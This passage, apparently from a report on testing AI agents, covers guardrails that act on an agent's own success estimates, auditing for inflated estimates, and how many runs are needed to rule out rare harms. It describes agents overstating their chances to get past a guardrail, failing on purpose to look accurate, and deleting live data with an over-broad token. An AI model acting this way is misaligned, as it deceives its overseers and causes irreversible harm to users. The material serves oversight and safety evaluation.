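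One alternative is to score the estimates separately, on tasks where the agent goes ahead whatever estimate it gives. The agent then gains nothing by overstating its chances, although a model that can tell these tasks from real ones might still inflate its estimates on the real ones. Another is to subtract the real loss from the reward. If a success earns one point and a failure loses five, acting at a probability of 0.6 earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 points on average, so the agent does better if the guardrail blocks the action. But this works only for damage that the developer can detect during training.

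An independent estimator is a separate model rewarded only for accuracy, so it gains nothing by letting the agent proceed. It also can't affect the outcome, whereas an agent rewarded only for accuracy could predict failure and then fail on purpose. An independent estimator can still make mistakes, and the separate reviewers in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* were badly overconfident.

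An auditor can test for inflated estimates by raising the guardrail's threshold. If many of an agent's estimates fall just above 0.83 when that is the threshold, and just above 0.90 after the auditor raises it to 0.90, the agent is probably adjusting its estimates to get permission.

### How many clean runs a rare harm needs

If an agent causes a certain harm in one run out of 1,000, the probability of seeing no harm in *n* independent runs is 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 runs. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 runs without the harm to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and needs more runs if the harm occurs in any of them.

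| Harmful runs seen | To show a rate below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 runs | 3,000 runs | 30,000 runs |
| 1 | 470 runs | 4,700 runs | 47,000 runs |
| 2 | 630 runs | 6,300 runs | 63,000 runs |

Even large studies run any particular agent too few times to rule out rare harms. Zhang and colleagues' 6,864 runs included only 286 for each combination of model, reasoning effort and harness. If one combination never caused a certain harm in those runs, we could conclude only that the harm's rate on such tasks was below about 1%.

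The runs also have to resemble the agent's real work, and a developer learns less from repeating 30 tasks 100 times than from running 3,000 different ones. If the auditor's checks detect only 90% of harmful runs, the number of runs needed rises to about 3,300. The developer has to start the test again after switching to a new model or substantially changing the prompt.

Testing the dangerous situations directly takes far fewer runs. Suppose one run in 50 gives the agent an opportunity to delete live data. If it does so in fewer than one in 20 of those cases, the overall rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 59 tests without a deletion are enough to show this with 95% confidence. But the developer has to know how often the opportunity arises and which situations to test. PocketOS probably would not have tested whether the agent would delete a storage volume, because it didn't know its token allowed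 that.
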